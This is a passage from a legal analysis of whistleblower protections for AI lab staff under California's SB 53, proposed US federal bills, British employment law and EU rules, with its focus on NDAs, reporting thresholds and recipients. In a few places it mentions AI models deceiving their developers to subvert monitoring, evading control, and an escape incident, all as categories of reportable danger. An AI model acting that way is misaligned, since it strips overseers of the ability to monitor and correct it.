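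However, SB 53's ban on contracts that "prevent" a report is weaker than the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids any action to "impede" one. A duty to notify the company after reporting may be lawful under SB 53, because it makes reporting harder without preventing it. The Act also gives no agency a clear role like the SEC's in reviewing contracts, so an employee would probably have to sue to challenge one.

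### One route for violations and another for dangers

SB 53 gives employees two ways to make a protected report.

| | Violation of SB 53 or another law | Danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any employee | Covered employees only |
| To whom outside the lab | Any government or law enforcement agency | California's Attorney General or a federal authority |
| To whom inside the lab | A manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A manager, or a covered employee with that authority |
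| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |

The first route comes mostly from section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves for employees who are not covered. This route has become much more useful because SB 53 gave labs new legal duties, and employees can report violations of them. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the AI law research institute LawAI, calls this the Act's major success. An employee can now report that a lab made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, left required information out of a transparency report, or failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days.

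A critical safety incident can occur without anyone being hurt. One example is a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lab that saw this and did not report it would be breaking the law, so any of its employees could report both the incident and the lab's failure to report it.

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Suppose a lab commits in its framework not to release a model that passes a certain bioweapons test until it has installed particular safeguards. If managers release the model without them, they have broken the law, and any employee may report it. Whether a release is a violation therefore depends partly on what the lab wrote in its framework. Bullock describes xAI's framework as barebones and its account of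 its risk practices as cursory. An xAI employee who sees a dangerous release may find that it broke no specific commitment, and would then have to use the second route.

### Who counts as a covered employee

The second route is open only to an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone whose job is to test whether models can help with biological weapons clearly qualifies, but a product engineer who happens to see the results probably does not.

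Many employees are neither clearly covered nor clearly excluded. LawAI points out that the definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if the theft causes a loss of property. Anyone working on information security is in some sense responsible for that risk, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a lab's staff. A narrow reading might cover only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely covered, but that courts may have to decide.

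The required notice may help employees work out whether they are covered. A lab must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by writing to each of them every year. A lab that sends letters has to decide who gets one, so receiving a letter is good evidence of being covered, but a posted notice doesn't show who qualifies.

Contractors don't qualify under either route. Earlier versions of the bill protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the legislature narrowed eligibility in late amendments. The Assembly rewrote the bill on September 5, 2025, about three weeks before the governor signed it. A California Assembly committee warned in its analysis that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

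The change matters because labs often hire outsiders for safety work, and a contractor who spends a year attacking a model to find its weaknesses may know more about its dangers than most employees. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one lab over a long period might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. That argument would not help someone employed by a separate testing organisation.

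### The threshold in numbers

A covered employee who reports a lawful danger must have reasonable cause to believe that it is "specific and substantial" and results from a catastrophic risk. The possible harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and come from a single incident that involves a model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
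- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The threshold depends on how bad the incident could be, not on expected deaths. In the invented examples below, expected deaths are the number of people who would die if the incident happened, multiplied by the chance of it happening.

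| Danger | Expected deaths | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance that a model helps someone release a pathogen that kills 2,000 | 20 | Yes, if a 1% chance is "material" |
| Near-certain nerve agent attack, with a model's expert help, that kills 49 and injures nobody | 49 | No |
| The same attack, but with two serious injuries as well | 49 | Probably, since 51 people are dead or seriously injured |
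| Near-certain cyberattack on hospitals, closely directed by criminals using a model, that kills 200 | 200 | No, because humans supervise the attack |
| 500 separate suicides after conversations with a chatbot | 500 | No, because there is no single incident of a listed kind |

The last two examples are the most troubling because they have the highest expected death tolls and the law does not cover them at all. The criticism that SB 53 ignores a risk of 49 deaths is less serious than it sounds, since an attack that killed 49 people would nearly always injure others.

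Suppose a covered employee finds that a model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. They estimate a 5% chance that someone will attempt an attack with it within a year, a 10% chance that the attempt will succeed, and a 30% chance that a successful attack will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Multiplying these gives a 0.15% chance, or about 1 in 670, of an attack that harms that many people within the year. If the employee thought large attacks were ten times less likely, the chance would be about 1 in 6,700. Real employees would not know these numbers.

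SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but sets no minimum probability. A judge might weigh the small chance against the size of the disaster, as courts do in securities cases. An employee needs only reasonable cause for the belief, so a wrong estimate would not by itself remove protection. But the employee would have to decide whether to report before knowing how a judge would treat a 1 in 670 chance.

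SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people could easily find without an AI model, and risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Under the second exclusion, a researcher who objected to a lawful military use of a model could not rely on the danger route, regardless of how many people that use might kill.

### Who may receive the report

The Act doesn't define the "federal authority" to which a covered employee may report a danger that breaks no law, and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. Employees may also lack protection if they report such a danger to California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that agency receives the labs' own reports of critical safety incidents. The general whistleblower law lets employees report violations to the office, but SB 53 doesn't list it as a recipient for reports of dangers that break no law.

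Covered employees can report to a hotline run by the Attorney General. Their reports are exempt from public records requests, which reduces the chance that trade secrets or dangerous technical details will become public. The Attorney General may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or a state agency, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

It is less clear what the Attorney General could do about a danger that breaks no law. The office can sue a large developer for violating SB 53, but it has no grounds to sue a lab that has broken no law. LawAI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. An employee's report could therefore be fully protected, and the lab could still release the model on schedule.

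### The anonymous channel inside the lab

The lab itself can act fastest, and SB 53 requires every large developer to give covered employees an anonymous way to report to it. The process has three steps:

1. A covered employee reports a danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, without giving a name.
2. Every month, the lab tells that person how its investigation is going and what it has done in response.
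3. At least once a quarter, the lab shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone the report accuses of wrongdoing.

To send the monthly updates, the lab needs a system that lets it reply to anonymous reports. The quarterly step is probably more valuable. Even if a manager who wants to release a model dismisses a junior researcher's warning, the directors will still see it and can't later claim they weren't told.

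An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. According to LawAI, someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion has used the channel properly, but may have no claim under the Act if the lab identifies and fires them.

The lab may not find it hard to work out who sent a report. Perhaps only six people saw the test result, and SB 53 does not expressly forbid the lab to look for the sender. It also doesn't specify who must run the reporting channel. If the lab's own lawyers run it, they owe their duty to the company, not to the person reporting. The general whistleblower law probably protects any employee who reports a violation through the channel, but a lab doesn't have to open the channel to employees SB 53 doesn't cover.

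### Which labs the Act covers

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The extra duties apply only to large developers, which are those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including the revenue of affiliated companies.

In January 2026 LawAI listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list is almost certainly longer now. Labs rarely publish how much computing they use, but Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the labs that would be audited under a federal bill with similar definitions. Because the Act counts affiliates' revenue, xAI probably became a large developer when SpaceX bought it.

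The whistleblower rules are part of California's labor law, so whether they protect someone depends on the employee's contract as well as the company. They would not ordinarily protect Google DeepMind's researchers in London, even if Google is a large developer.

### The federal bills

Congress has considered several bills that would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide, and none appears to have become law by early December 2026.

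| Proposal | Danger that breaks no law | Waivers and forced arbitration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Covers a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger | Bars both | In a Senate committee since May 2025 |
| Amendment to the annual defense bill | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Proposed in June 2026; no sign of adoption |
| Great American AI Act | Does not cover it | Bars waivers and, it seems, forced arbitration | Draft released in June 2026 |
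| FRONTIER Act | No whistleblower protection | None | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate in 2025, with sponsors from both parties. According to LawAI, the dispute over OpenAI's exit papers had helped convince legislators that such a law was needed. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors of almost any business, not just frontier labs. They could report to a regulator, the police, any member of Congress or a manager. Protected reports would include those about security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced AI system.

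The federal bill's standard of danger has no casualty threshold and no list of things the model must do. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labor law blog OnLabor, gives the example of an employee who learns that a chatbot is contributing to users' psychotic episodes. That is very unlikely to be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it is a substantial and specific danger to public health. The employee who foresaw the OpenAI model's escape would also have a much better case under the bill, because they would not have to predict more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

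The bill's drafting is a problem, though, because it protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not reports of the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues object that no comparable federal law includes this phrase and that an employer could call any response appropriate, however superficial. They also say a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response. That somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes there was such a failure.

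Timing may be a bigger problem. Someone who finds a danger on Monday and tells a manager on Tuesday may not yet have a failure by the lab to report, because the lab has not had time to respond. The phrase could therefore exclude the earliest and most useful warnings. New York's law handles this better because it protects a report of the danger itself and has a separate rule about telling the employer first.

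The federal bill does less about contracts than California's law. Nobody could sign away the rights it creates, and an employer could not force a retaliation claim into private arbitration. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes this as overriding NDAs and non-disparagement agreements, but the bill would do so only once someone has made a protected report. A lab could keep using the same broad NDA without penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 and ban the clauses themselves. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, on the chilling effect of unenforceable NDAs.

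The bill was still in committee in late May 2026, a year after its introduction, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Because Congress passes that act every year, the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote. S. 1792 already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them.

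Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in the same month. It would protect people from retaliation only if they report a violation of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Bullock calls this a serious defect because state laws already protect most reports of violations. Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to change the provision.

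The draft could also leave some California employees worse off. For three years, it would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while leaving general laws in place. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to every industry, but SB 53's whistleblower rules might not, because they apply only to frontier developers. If the draft displaced them, Californians could still report violations under Section 1102.5, but employees covered by SB 53 would lose their protection for reporting a lawful danger. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would raise leading state whistleblower laws to a national standard, but for reports of lawful dangers, it could remove a state protection instead of extending it nationally.

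House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported. In July, legislators introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), which would require audits and transparency reports. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the new bill omits the whistleblower section and that its sponsor lists SB 53 among the state laws the bill would displace. The bill would let members of the public report incidents to the federal government in confidence, but it would not stop a lab from firing an employee who did so.

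These bills will expire if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then take over the majority (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

### Should the threshold be high?

SB 53 limits its danger route to people whose work covers critical safety incidents. The first argument for this limit is that it should produce better-informed reports, since LawAI acknowledges that these people are likely to be the best judges of a risk. Fewer weak reports would also help a regulator with few AI specialists, which could easily miss a serious report among hundreds of weak ones.

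Confidentiality is another reason. Any report may contain trade secrets or details that would help someone misuse the model, and each additional copy increases the risk of a leak. Companies have a legitimate interest in limiting that risk.

Neither argument supports the casualty threshold very well. An expert can be just as well informed about a danger to 30 people as about one to 3,000. The number of possible victims also has little to do with how secret the evidence is. SB 53 already deals with leaks by limiting reports to officials and colleagues and keeping them out of public records.

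The main objection to the 50-person threshold is that uncertainty deters people from reporting. An employee may have to estimate how many people a new kind of accident would hurt, and a bad guess could end their career. LawAI expects this effect and says the threshold has no precedent. New York's standard can cover a serious danger to a single person. Federal employees have relied on wording similar to New York's for decades, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe.

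The legislature probably set the threshold with companies' own reports in mind, since it used nearly the same definition to decide which risks a lab must assess and publish. A high threshold there spares companies from reporting every minor harm. Protecting an employee who talks to a regulator burdens a lab far less. That may be why even some commentators who usually oppose AI regulation, such as Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, have reacted favorably to AI whistleblower bills, as LawAI observes. New York's standard is the better model for a whistleblower law, and California could adopt it while keeping the higher threshold for companies' own reports.

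### The first year of SB 53

No 2026 lawsuit or report to the Attorney General under SB 53's whistleblower provisions is publicly known. This is weak evidence of how often employees have used the provisions, because the reports are confidential and an employee who is never punished has no reason to sue.

From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised, combined information each year about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This should provide better evidence, but it will leave out warnings that went only to a manager or a federal agency. A low number of reports could therefore mean that labs are fixing problems internally, that employees are afraid, or that few of them know about the law.

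Some disputes at labs would have fallen outside SB 53's danger route anyway. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after the executive objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused the executive of sex discrimination, which the executive denies. Harm to children from a consumer product would not normally be a catastrophic risk under the Act, though New York's standard might cover it.

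### The three disclosures under danger laws

In Case 1, if the omitted test makes the lab's risk report misleading, any employee of a California lab that SB 53 covers may tell a government agency without having to show that anyone is in danger. In New York, the researcher may have to tell a supervisor first, unless an exception applies, such as when the supervisor already knows about the omission and won't correct it. The federal bill would be less certain to help, because it covers violations of federal law and the lab may have broken only a state law.

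These laws add the most in Case 2. A safety researcher in California is probably a covered employee, so SB 53 overrides the NDA and bars retaliation if the researcher takes the warning to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The danger must be of a listed kind and large enough. A warning that the model "could help someone kill thousands with a pathogen" would qualify, but a warning of serious but smaller harm would not. New York law would protect both warnings, subject to its rule about telling a supervisor, but it would not expressly limit the NDA.

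In Case 3, the same warning goes to the public. Neither state's law protects it, nor would the federal bill. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public warnings when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Protection is also less certain for former employees in California, because SB 53 refers only to a covered "employee", whereas New York's law and the federal bill expressly include former ones. A researcher who wants to warn the Attorney General about a lawful danger is therefore more clearly protected before resigning.

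## British and European rules on gag clauses

British law sometimes protects a researcher who warns the public about a danger that involves no lawbreaking, which none of the American laws described so far clearly does. It covers the London staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Union has separate rules, which have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026 and matter to staff at the American labs' offices in Dublin and Paris.

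### What a British worker may disclose

The British protection is in the Employment Rights Act 1996, to which Parliament added a part on whistleblowing in 1998. Under *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2022), the text of that part, a worker must disclose information and reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest. The worker must also reasonably believe that the information tends to show at least one of six things:

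- a crime;
- a breach of a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- danger to "the health or safety of any individual";
- damage to the environment;
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list.

Because the Act lists danger separately from lawbreaking, a worker who reports a danger doesn't have to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Danger to one person is enough, whereas SB 53 sets a casualty threshold. The danger or breach can be abroad, and the law broken can be foreign. A researcher in London who thinks a lab's risk report violates SB 53 can therefore make a qualifying disclosure about it under British law.

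The Act covers a danger that exists now or is "likely", which makes it harder to apply to catastrophic risks. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a suspected breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. Few researchers would say a catastrophe is that probable. But under the Act, the question is whether someone is likely to be *endangered*, and even a small chance of death can endanger a person. If a lab is about to release a model that might help someone make a nerve agent, the release will probably put people in danger even if an attack remains improbable. This seems the better reading, though no tribunal appears to have applied it to AI.

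The worker must also disclose information, and a bare accusation may not count. In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2009), the appeal tribunal said that a hospital worker who reports that the wards have not been cleaned for two weeks conveys information, but one who says only that the hospital is breaking health and safety rules does not. Later rulings softened this distinction but still require some specific facts. "This company is reckless" would probably fail this test, while "the model gave testers a usable recipe, and the release is still set for March" would probably pass.

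A disclosure doesn't qualify if making it is a crime. That could matter to lab staff who work on classified government projects, because the Official Secrets Act 1989 can make their disclosures criminal.

The Act covers current and former staff, agency workers and many contractors. Unlike SB 53, it doesn't limit reports of danger to people with safety jobs.

### Conditions that depend on the listener

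A qualifying disclosure is protected only if the worker makes it to a permitted recipient. The conditions are stricter for recipients further removed from the employer.

| Listener | Extra conditions |
|---|---|
| The employer | None |
| A lawyer, when seeking legal advice | None |
| A "prescribed person", usually a regulator | The worker reasonably believes that the matter is within that body's remit and that the information is substantially true |
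| Anyone else, including the press | The worker reasonably believes that the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain and is behaving reasonably, and one of three further conditions applies |
| Anyone else, if the matter is "exceptionally serious" | The same beliefs and conduct, without the three further conditions |

The worker needs to meet only one of the three further conditions. The first is that the worker reasonably expects to be punished for telling the employer or the regulator. The second is that no regulator is prescribed for the subject and the worker reasonably believes the employer would probably hide or destroy the evidence. The third is that the worker has already told the employer or the regulator substantially the same thing. The third condition has no fixed waiting period, but a tribunal would consider what the employer or regulator had done about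 the first report, or could have been expected to do.

A worker can skip all three if the matter is exceptionally serious. The official guidance in *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* says that the legislation does not define this term and that tribunals and courts decide case by case. A credible risk of mass death should meet any sensible definition. The requirement to act reasonably is less predictable, because a tribunal must look in particular at who received the information. A short warning to a specialist journalist is easier to defend than posting full test results online.

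### No AI body on the list

The government's list of prescribed persons, *Whistleblowing*, was updated on November 26, 2025, and appears to include no body responsible for AI as such. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, is not on the list. This is a serious gap because a DeepMind researcher who took a dangerous test result to the institute, whose officials are best able to understand it, would have to meet the same conditions as one who took it to a newspaper.

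The nearest alternative is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. Its remit on the list includes dangers to the public from people's work, which seems to cover training and releasing AI models. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also requires employers to protect the public from the risks of their business as far as is reasonably practicable. On a broad reading, a reckless release could therefore be illegal in Britain even without a law on AI. But the HSE has no public record of treating an AI model this way, and it would need outside help to judge one.

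Ofcom, the communications regulator, is a prescribed person for online services covered by the Online Safety Act, which could include some chatbots. The Information Commissioner is one for data protection. Neither remit is well suited to a warning about biological weapons. Workers can also tell their member of Parliament, who can question ministers but can't inspect a lab.

Ministers can add a body to the list by order, without a new Act. Adding the AI Security Institute would be easy and useful. Lab staff could then report concerns to experts under the lighter conditions, and the labs would not have to publish anything.

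### What section 43J does to a contract

Section 43J of the 1996 Act makes any term of an agreement between a worker and an employer void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. The section applies to job contracts and settlements, regardless of when the parties signed them or what they called the clause. The NDA in the three example cases is therefore void where it would stop a protected disclosure, but otherwise binding.

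British law offers less protection against clauses that discourage reports without prohibiting them. A clause requiring workers to notify their employer of a report may be enforceable because it doesn't "preclude" the report, although the SEC would treat it as an impediment. Workers must also judge whether a disclosure is protected before relying on section 43J, and if they are wrong, the employer can enforce the whole clause.

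A lab that sues a whistleblower over a protected disclosure might end up owing compensation. *Suing whistleblowers for a breach of confidence is not a viable strategy*, a law firm's note, describes an appeal over whether a worker could treat such a lawsuit as retaliation. English law normally gives people immunity for what they say and do in court proceedings, but the court held that the whistleblowing statute overrides that immunity, since employers could otherwise escape liability by suing.

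Older case law offers a second defense. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former technicians gave the press internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a breathalyser used by the police. The Court of Appeal allowed a newspaper to use the documents because drivers might be wrongly convicted, and it did not require proof that the manufacturer had done anything wrong. The facts closely resemble the situation of a lab employee with worrying test results. But the court was considering a newspaper's right to publish, and it did not say that the technicians could safely break their contracts.

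### The DeepMind clause

Google DeepMind's older London contracts ban criticism of the company for life. Section 43J voids that ban for protected disclosures, but most criticism is opinion, which usually doesn't qualify. A former researcher who says that a particular model endangers the public, and gives supporting facts, may be protected, while one who says that Google's leaders can't be trusted with powerful AI is probably still formally bound by the clause.

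Sofia Liguori's criticism of Google's military work mixes factual warnings with moral objections. The Act covers danger to people in Gaza just as it covers danger to people in London, and repeating facts the audience already knows can still be a disclosure. A tribunal would have to separate the warnings from the objections and then decide whether speaking to the BBC was reasonable, so nobody could have told Liguori in advance exactly which statements were protected.

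This uncertainty is a good reason to want the clause deleted. In early November, Google had changed only its terms for new hires. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that the company is now looking at amending existing contracts too. The article also says that about 1,200 London staff will soon vote on whether a union should represent them. Management argues that the union could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. That is roughly right for compulsory bargaining, because the statutory procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the parties agree to more. Even if the staff win their vote, removing the clause may therefore still depend on Google's goodwill or its fear of losing them.

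Even without it, former staff would need the 1996 Act to reveal an unpublished test result, because the confidentiality clause would remain.

### Workers have to enforce the law themselves

No British agency fines AI labs for the wording of their contracts. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can receive a protected disclosure, but its *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers* states that it has no enforcement role under the whistleblowing legislation. Google can therefore keep a partly void clause in its contracts without penalty.

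Finance is an exception, because the Financial Conduct Authority requires many of the firms it regulates to state in settlement agreements that nothing in them prevents a protected disclosure. It also bars those firms from asking workers to declare that they have made no such disclosure, a declaration D. E. Shaw asked for in the United States. A similar rule for AI labs would be simple to write, but the labs would first need a regulator.

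A worker who suffers retaliation has to bring a claim in an employment tribunal. Compensation for a whistleblower's dismissal has no upper limit, which benefits highly paid workers such as AI researchers, but complicated cases often take more than a year to reach a hearing. The share of claims that workers win at a hearing is a poor measure of how strong claims are in general, because most claims settle or end before judgment and employers have most reason to settle the strong ones.

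*Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*, research published by the government, lists the framework's aims as protecting workers who have made disclosures, providing redress and encouraging a better culture among employers and regulators. The first two aims help people who have already spoken. Someone still deciding whether to speak has to trust that a tribunal will later agree that their belief was reasonable, their motive was proper and the recipient was suitable.

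### The new limits on harassment NDAs

Britain is about to restrict gag clauses more directly, but only for speech about harassment and discrimination. Section 24 of the Employment Rights Act 2025 adds section 202A to the 1996 Act, which will void terms that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination connected with their work, or about how the employer responded. The Department for Business and Trade's consultation paper *Make Work Pay* (2026) confirms that this includes non-disparagement clauses. Unlike whistleblowers, these workers will not have to justify whom they tell.

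Employers will still be able to buy silence through an "excepted agreement". Hill Dickinson's *Make Work Pay* (2026) lists the conditions the government has proposed:

- The worker receives independent legal advice.
- The worker asks for confidentiality in writing.
- The worker has 14 days to withdraw, and can't waive them.
- The agreement covers only conduct that has already happened.

The last condition would stop employers from using an ordinary job contract to hide future harassment. Even under an excepted agreement, the worker could talk to the police, lawyers, regulators and close family, among others.

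None of this was in force in early December 2026. In late October, Hill Dickinson expected the change to take effect in September 2027. On November 24 the government brought it forward to January 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026). Jones (2026) reports in *Young women should not meet adults alone at work, says Phillipson* that freelancers will not be covered at first, a gap that ministers acknowledge.

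The new section 202A covers only harassment and discrimination, so it won't help someone warning about an AI model. The government's *Non disclosure agreements factsheet* says the changes will not affect legitimate NDAs over commercially sensitive information. The section also won't apply to agreements made before it takes effect, so it won't change DeepMind's existing contracts, even on harassment.

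A related change, also due in January, will let victims of crime speak to anyone despite an NDA. The Department for Business and Trade says it also covers "direct witnesses", but the existing law on victims' NDAs uses a definition that requires the person to have suffered harm. If the new law keeps that definition, a researcher would not normally qualify just by watching a manager falsify a safety report.

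### The EU Whistleblower Directive

Britain left the EU before it had to adopt the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which sets minimum standards for national laws. The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and data protection. Breaches include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it, but the Directive does not cover reports of a danger that involves no breach.

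Countries may go further, and Ireland and France do. Ireland's list of reportable wrongdoing, much like Britain's, includes danger to anyone's health or safety. France protects reports of a threat to the public interest. An employee in the Dublin or Paris office of an American lab may therefore have a right to report a danger that breaks no law, where a colleague in Germany would not.

On contracts, the Directive is stronger than the British Act in several respects:

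- Article 24 bars employers from using any agreement or policy to waive or limit the rights it creates, and this includes agreements to take disputes to arbitration.
- A person who makes a protected report is not liable for breaking a confidentiality clause if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The same protection extends to trade secrets.
- If the person then suffers some harm at work, the employer has to prove that it had another good reason.
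- Countries must penalise anyone who hinders a report or brings a vexatious lawsuit against the person who made it.

The protection for trade secrets is especially valuable to lab staff, because California's and Washington's gag-clause laws offer nothing so clear.

Ireland's version of the waiver ban, section 23 of the *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (Law Reform Commission, 2014), voids terms that "prohibit or restrict" protected disclosures. A duty to get permission or notify the employer could be a restriction even if it isn't a prohibition, so an Irish employee has a better argument against such a clause than a British employee does.

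Under the Directive, a worker may report to a public authority without telling the employer, and the authority normally has three months to give feedback. Going public is usually protected only if the worker has first reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action in time. The worker can skip that step if they reasonably believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", that an authority would probably not deal with it, or that reporting to one would lead to retaliation. The Directive gives the risk of irreversible damage as an example of such a danger, and most catastrophic risks fit that description.

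The rights depend on national laws, which several governments were slow to pass. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined five countries for missing the deadline, including Germany, which was ordered to pay €34 million.

### Breaches of the AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Directive to breaches of that Act. Before then, the Directive protected someone who reported such a breach only if the breach also fell under another field of EU law that the Directive lists.

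The change matters because some dangers are also legal breaches under the AI Act. Companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market must test the models, secure them against theft, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. Systemic risks include foreseeable large-scale harm to public health or safety, with no minimum number of casualties. If a lab releases a gravely dangerous model without adequate safeguards, an employee may have good grounds to suspect that the lab has breached its duty to reduce the risk.

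A lab that has properly assessed a risk and taken reasonable precautions may be meeting its duty under the Act even if one of its researchers still finds the model frightening. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies place on the EU market, so a lab that uses a dangerous model only inside its California offices might not break any EU rule.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can report in any official EU language, stay anonymous, and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. This is a much better option than a British researcher has, because the AI Office has relevant expertise and, since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers and fine them.

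The EU Whistleblower Directive may not protect people outside the EU who report to the AI Office. An employee in San Francisco can send the office a report, but the Directive would give them little help against a Californian employer. The AI Office is not a prescribed person under British law, so a DeepMind researcher in London who reports to it would have to meet Britain's conditions for wider disclosure to be protected.

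The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, does not appear to have delayed Article 87 or the duties for general-purpose models. The National Law Review reports that the amendment did postpone the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Until those duties apply, a worker can't report a failure to meet them as a breach of the AI Act. The delay therefore affects people who build or use such systems more than it affects researchers at frontier labs.

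### The three disclosures in London and Dublin

In Case 1, the London researcher knows that the risk report leaves out a failed test. The omission may show a breach of a legal obligation, including a foreign one, or the concealment of a danger. The researcher can tell the HSE if they reasonably believe that the omission bears on public safety. Telling the AI Security Institute is riskier unless they have already told the lab. The same researcher in Dublin could report a suspected breach of the AI Act directly to the AI Office, and the NDA would not stop them.

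British law improves on American law outside New York most clearly in Case 2. Any worker at the lab may report the danger even though it breaks no law, whatever their job and however many people are at risk, and section 43J overrides the NDA. The weakness is again the choice of recipient, because the HSE is the only plausible regulator on the list. The Dublin researcher can rely on Ireland's broader law, or on the Directive if the danger suggests that the lab has neglected its duty to reduce systemic risks.

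The public warning in Case 3 can be protected in both cities. In London, a former employee who reasonably believes the warning is substantially true could argue that the danger is exceptionally serious, or that they had already told the lab about it and the lab did nothing. If a tribunal agreed that going public was reasonable, the NDA and the non-disparagement clause would both be void insofar as they barred the warning. The researcher would have to stick closely to the facts and could not speak out for money. Selling the story to a newspaper would probably forfeit the protection, however serious the danger.

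## Warnings to the public, the press and outside evaluators

Most American whistleblower laws cover only reports to the government or inside the company, so they seldom protect someone who warns the public, a journalist or one of the independent organisations that test AI models for danger.

### Why the listener often decides the case

Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, the two Boeing auditors whose Sarbanes-Oxley claim failed in 2011, began complaining to managers in February 2007 about pressure to rate the company's internal controls as effective. A reporter left them messages in April, but they didn't reply at first because they hoped to settle the matter internally. Neumann spoke to the reporter in May, and Tides sent her internal emails and documents in July. Boeing fired both for breaking its rules on releasing company information. Under one policy, Boeing presumed that all non-public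 information was proprietary, confidential or a trade secret.

In *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, the auditors argued that a newspaper story can prompt regulators or Congress to act. Judge Silverman (2011) rejected this argument because it would protect almost any disclosure to anyone. The court concluded that Congress had meant to protect only reports to people with the "capacity or authority to act effectively on the information". The auditors might have had a claim if they had sent the same emails to the SEC.

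Federal employees have more freedom, because the Whistleblower Protection Act covers "any disclosure" of the wrongdoing and dangers it lists, and courts have applied it to disclosures to the press. The Act does not protect the release of information that the law specifically forbids releasing, or that an executive order keeps secret for defense or foreign policy reasons. Lab employees have no equivalent protection, and LawAI points out that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent.

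### The federal immunity for trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A lab's training methods are an obvious example. The U.S. Congress's *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA)* let owners sue over stolen trade secrets in federal court. It also created an immunity for some whistleblowers, which is now section 1833(b) in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter. A disclosure has to meet three conditions:

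1. The person discloses the secret to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer.
2. They do so in confidence.
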